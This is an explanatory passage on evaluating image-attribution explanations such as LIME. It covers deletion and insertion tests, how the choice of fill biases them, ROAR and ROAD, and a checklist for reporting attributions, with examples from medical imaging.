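The increase in the second row is too large to be chance, but the study had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the same ten photographs again, without any explanation. None of the test cases was a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME makes people distrust bad models in particular or just makes them more suspicious of any model. Snow was also a very easy cue to identify, since it covers a large area and has an everyday name. The 2016 paper contains no measurement of how faithful LIME's explanations are for an ordinary image network.

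### The deletion test

A deletion test needs no planted feature. It removes superpixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes, the usual summary is the area under the curve of these scores, where a smaller area means a better ranking. A second version removes the superpixels with the lowest attributions first, and there a larger area is better.

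The frog rule, $f=0.1+0.4z_1+0.4z_1z_2$, shows why both versions are useful. The score is 0.9 before any deletion, and deleting the face, then the feet, then the leaf gives 0.1 each time, for an average of 0.3 over the four scores. No order gives a lower average, but deleting the leaf before the feet gives the same one, because the score has already fallen to 0.1 without the face. The highest-first test therefore cannot detect that the second ranking is wrong. The lowest-first test can, because it gives an average of 0.6 for the correct ranking and 0.5 for the wrong one.

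An average of 0.3 is hard to interpret on its own, so the user compares it with the averages for random rankings. For the frog, the six possible orders average 0.43. For a real photograph, the user can draw 99 random orders, and a ranking with no information would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of them. A curve in the middle of the random ones is a bad result. The random orders should shuffle the same superpixels, because deleting scattered pixels damages a picture differently. If the superpixels differ greatly in size, the curves should plot the score against the area removed. Otherwise, a ranking could do well just by putting large patches first.

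### Why the test is partly circular

A deletion test replaces parts of the image with a fill, and it favours explanations computed with the same fill. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is exactly the drop in the model's score when the fill replaces that superpixel, so LIME gets the best possible result in a deletion test with the same fill, even if the fill is unsuitable.

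Picard and colleagues proved that the choice of fill can also determine which method wins. Consider the model $f=x_1+3x_2$ and an input with $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.1$. Replacing the first pixel with zero lowers the score by 0.9, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.3. A test with a zero fill therefore rewards methods that rank the first pixel higher, such as occlusion and integrated gradients. If the test instead adds random noise to each pixel, the size of the change depends only on the weight, and the second pixel matters three times as much. Such a test rewards the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. (In their proof the noise lies between 0 and 1, so with positive weights it would raise the score instead of lowering it. The order depends only on the weights either way.)

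In deletion tests of more than 15 attribution methods for deep networks, run on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the ranking of the methods changed with the fill used to replace the deleted pixels. The fills included Gaussian noise, uniform noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. Someone could probably make a particular method rank first by choosing the right fill.

A deletion test can also miss an explanation's mistake when both use the same fill. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) points out that selecting an important feature cannot improve the deletion result if the feature already looks like the fill. For example, if an explanation misses the importance of a black cat because the fill is black, a deletion test with a black fill will not reveal the mistake.

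The insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of fill and restores the parts with the highest attributions first. Its rankings of methods depended much less on the fill, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, so methods score well mainly by quickly making the picture look normal again. Picard and colleagues also found that fills traded off removing information against keeping pictures close to the training data. Their own fill, an image optimised to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, improves this trade-off but requires access to the network's internals.

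A sensible compromise is to run the deletion test with at least two fills that the explanation did not use. It is good evidence for the explanation if its ranking beats the random rankings with all of them. If it beats them only with the original fill, the test shows little more than that the program works.

### How much of the drop comes from the fill

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much the fill itself contributes to the drop in accuracy when pixels are removed. They removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded ResNet-50's accuracy. They replaced the removed pixels with uniform noise, the picture's average colour, or strong blur. Accuracy fell fastest with noise in both orders.

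One argument is that filling a patch with its average colour already removes all the relevant information, so any further loss with noise must be an artefact. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the outline of a flat patch can still carry information, and noise may partly obscure that outline.

The main comparison uses blur because it reduced accuracy least when it replaced unimportant pixels. Removing such pixels should take away little information, so the resulting loss of accuracy serves as an estimate of the artefact. Important pixels form different patterns from unimportant ones, so the estimate includes a correction, measured by applying masks from other pictures, shifted sideways and up or down. The table gives the area between the original accuracy and the falling accuracy curve, multiplied by 100, and the part of that area that artefacts might explain.

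| Method | First 20% of pixels | Possible artefact | First 40% of pixels | Possible artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 5.7 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |

An area of 6.0 over the first 20% means accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on average, compared with 10.5 points for random removal. Every method still beats random removal after its whole artefact estimate is subtracted. The estimate assumes that artefacts depend on the mask's pattern and not on the picture, which Brocki and Chung acknowledge as a source of uncertainty. They didn't test LIME.

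*DECAF* (You, 2026) found that how a picture is gradually revealed can also inflate a model's response. The method reveals two versions of a picture step by step, for example with different backgrounds, and compares their scores at each step. If the two complete pictures get nearly the same score, the method counts any difference along the way as "fragility". In tests of 72 models, changing only how the pictures were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. Fragility more than quadrupled, while the part of the response that agreed with a real final difference barely changed.

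LIME users can make a similar comparison with single-patch occlusion, which tests a highly ranked patch in the otherwise intact picture.

### Retraining the model: ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the unfamiliar pictures by making them familiar. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has these steps:

1. Compute attributions for every picture in the training and test sets.
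2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour, and repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger drop means that the attributions found more of the useful pixels.

Retraining greatly affects how well a network classifies pictures with replaced pixels. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of the ImageNet pictures correctly. A ResNet-50 retrained on such pictures reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact pictures. Most of the information was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

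Another test used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. Features were removed in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last. When the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the useful features were being removed.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random in ROAR tests on three sets of photographs. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

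This contradicts Brocki and Chung's table, in which every method beats random. Brocki and Chung suggest that ROAR measures something else. If an explanation correctly highlights a combine harvester but covers only part of it, a retrained network can learn to use the rest of the harvester or the wheat around it. Accuracy then stays high even though the original network relied on the removed pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until all copies of a piece of redundant information are removed. To explain a network already in use, we need to know which pixels that network relies on, which is the question Brocki and Chung address. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels contain information that any network could use.

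ROAR also can't check an individual explanation. Applying it to LIME on ImageNet would require explaining about 1.28 million training images, which takes about 1.28 billion model queries at the default settings, before any retraining begins.

### Hiding the mask: ROAD

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem with ROAR: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect explanation highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network learns to use the hole's position, so its accuracy stays at 100% and ROAR gives the perfect explanation the worst possible rating.

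They express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered picture, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the picture, as with a grey fill.

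They fill in the missing pixels in a way that makes the mask hard to see. Noisy linear imputation replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, then adds a little noise to disguise the unnatural smoothness of the result. Where the neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. For example, if two missing pixels $a$ and $b$ lie in a single row between values of 0.2 and 0.8, they must satisfy $a=(0.2+b)/2$ and $b=(a+0.8)/2$, which gives $a=0.4$ and $b=0.6$ before the noise is added.

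With this fill, the highest-first and lowest-first tests ranked the methods much more consistently. Rong and colleagues also found that skipping the retraining saved up to 99% of the computation without significantly changing the results. They called the resulting procedure ROAD (RemOve And Debias). It is a deletion test with a better fill, and because it needs no retraining, it can also test the explanation of a single picture.

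*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the main objection to both benchmarks, which is that ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry attributions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* provides further evidence. Its method scored slightly below two rivals on ROAR, and smoothing its maps was enough to bring it level with them. One likely reason is that a single missing pixel is easier to reconstruct from its neighbours than a large missing area. A method that highlights scattered pixels would then score badly even if the network depends on them.

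LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same attribution, so its maps are smooth. ROAR or ROAD would therefore probably overrate it in a comparison with pixel-level gradients. Comparing LIME's ranking of superpixels with random rankings of the same superpixels removes that advantage.

### What to report

The settings affect the result so much that a heat map reported without them is nearly impossible to judge. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for published attributions as a suggestion, not an established standard. Their worked examples cover other methods, so the table below applies the checklist to the invented kingfisher explanation.

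| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and score | Network version and training data; probability of "kingfisher", 0.92 |
| Features and display | 40 superpixels from quickshift, with its settings; signed coefficients, five shown |
| Reference | Mid-grey; Gaussian noise with the same mean, σ = 0.05 and 0.2, clipped to 0–1 |
| Meaning of absence and nearness | Fill replaces the whole superpixel, with new noise for each copy; cosine distance, ν = 0.25 |
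| Sampling | Fair-coin masks, 1,000 copies per run |
| Guarantees | Coefficients need not add up to the score |
| Approximation error | Ten runs, seeds listed; standard error 0.01; ridge penalty 1 |
| Sanity check | Coefficients nearly vanish when the network's weights are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | R² of 0.7 on fresh copies; beats 99 of 99 random orders with blur and 97 of 99 with black; same top three in every run with the same fill |
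| Known weaknesses | The water's rank depends on the fill |

The sanity check comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained network's weights with random ones to see whether the explanations changed. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. LIME should pass easily, because random weights change the scores it fits the surrogate to. Someone who can only send queries to a model can't change its weights, so they have to leave this item blank. Sarpong and Commey also advise against relying on a single measure of faithfulness, since Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures agree only weakly.

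Medical images need extra care with the fill. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 100 studies of software that analyses microscope images of tissue. They warn that a solid-colour patch doesn't resemble real tissue and distorts the attributions. Independent Gaussian noise doesn't resemble tissue either, so the same concern applies to it. The reviewers also expect an explanation to remain stable across scanners and stains. A user can check this by comparing the explanations for two scans of the same slide.

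Their recommendations distinguish causal validity from causability, which reports often combine. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, which deletion tests and ROAR are meant to measure. It has causability if it helps a pathologist reach a medically meaningful understanding. Experts must judge this against established criteria, such as the Gleason system for grading prostate cancer. A report should give the two results separately. For example, if a heat map highlights the edge of the slide and covering the edge changes the model's diagnosis, the explanation is medically useless to the pathologist but correctly identifies a fault in the model.
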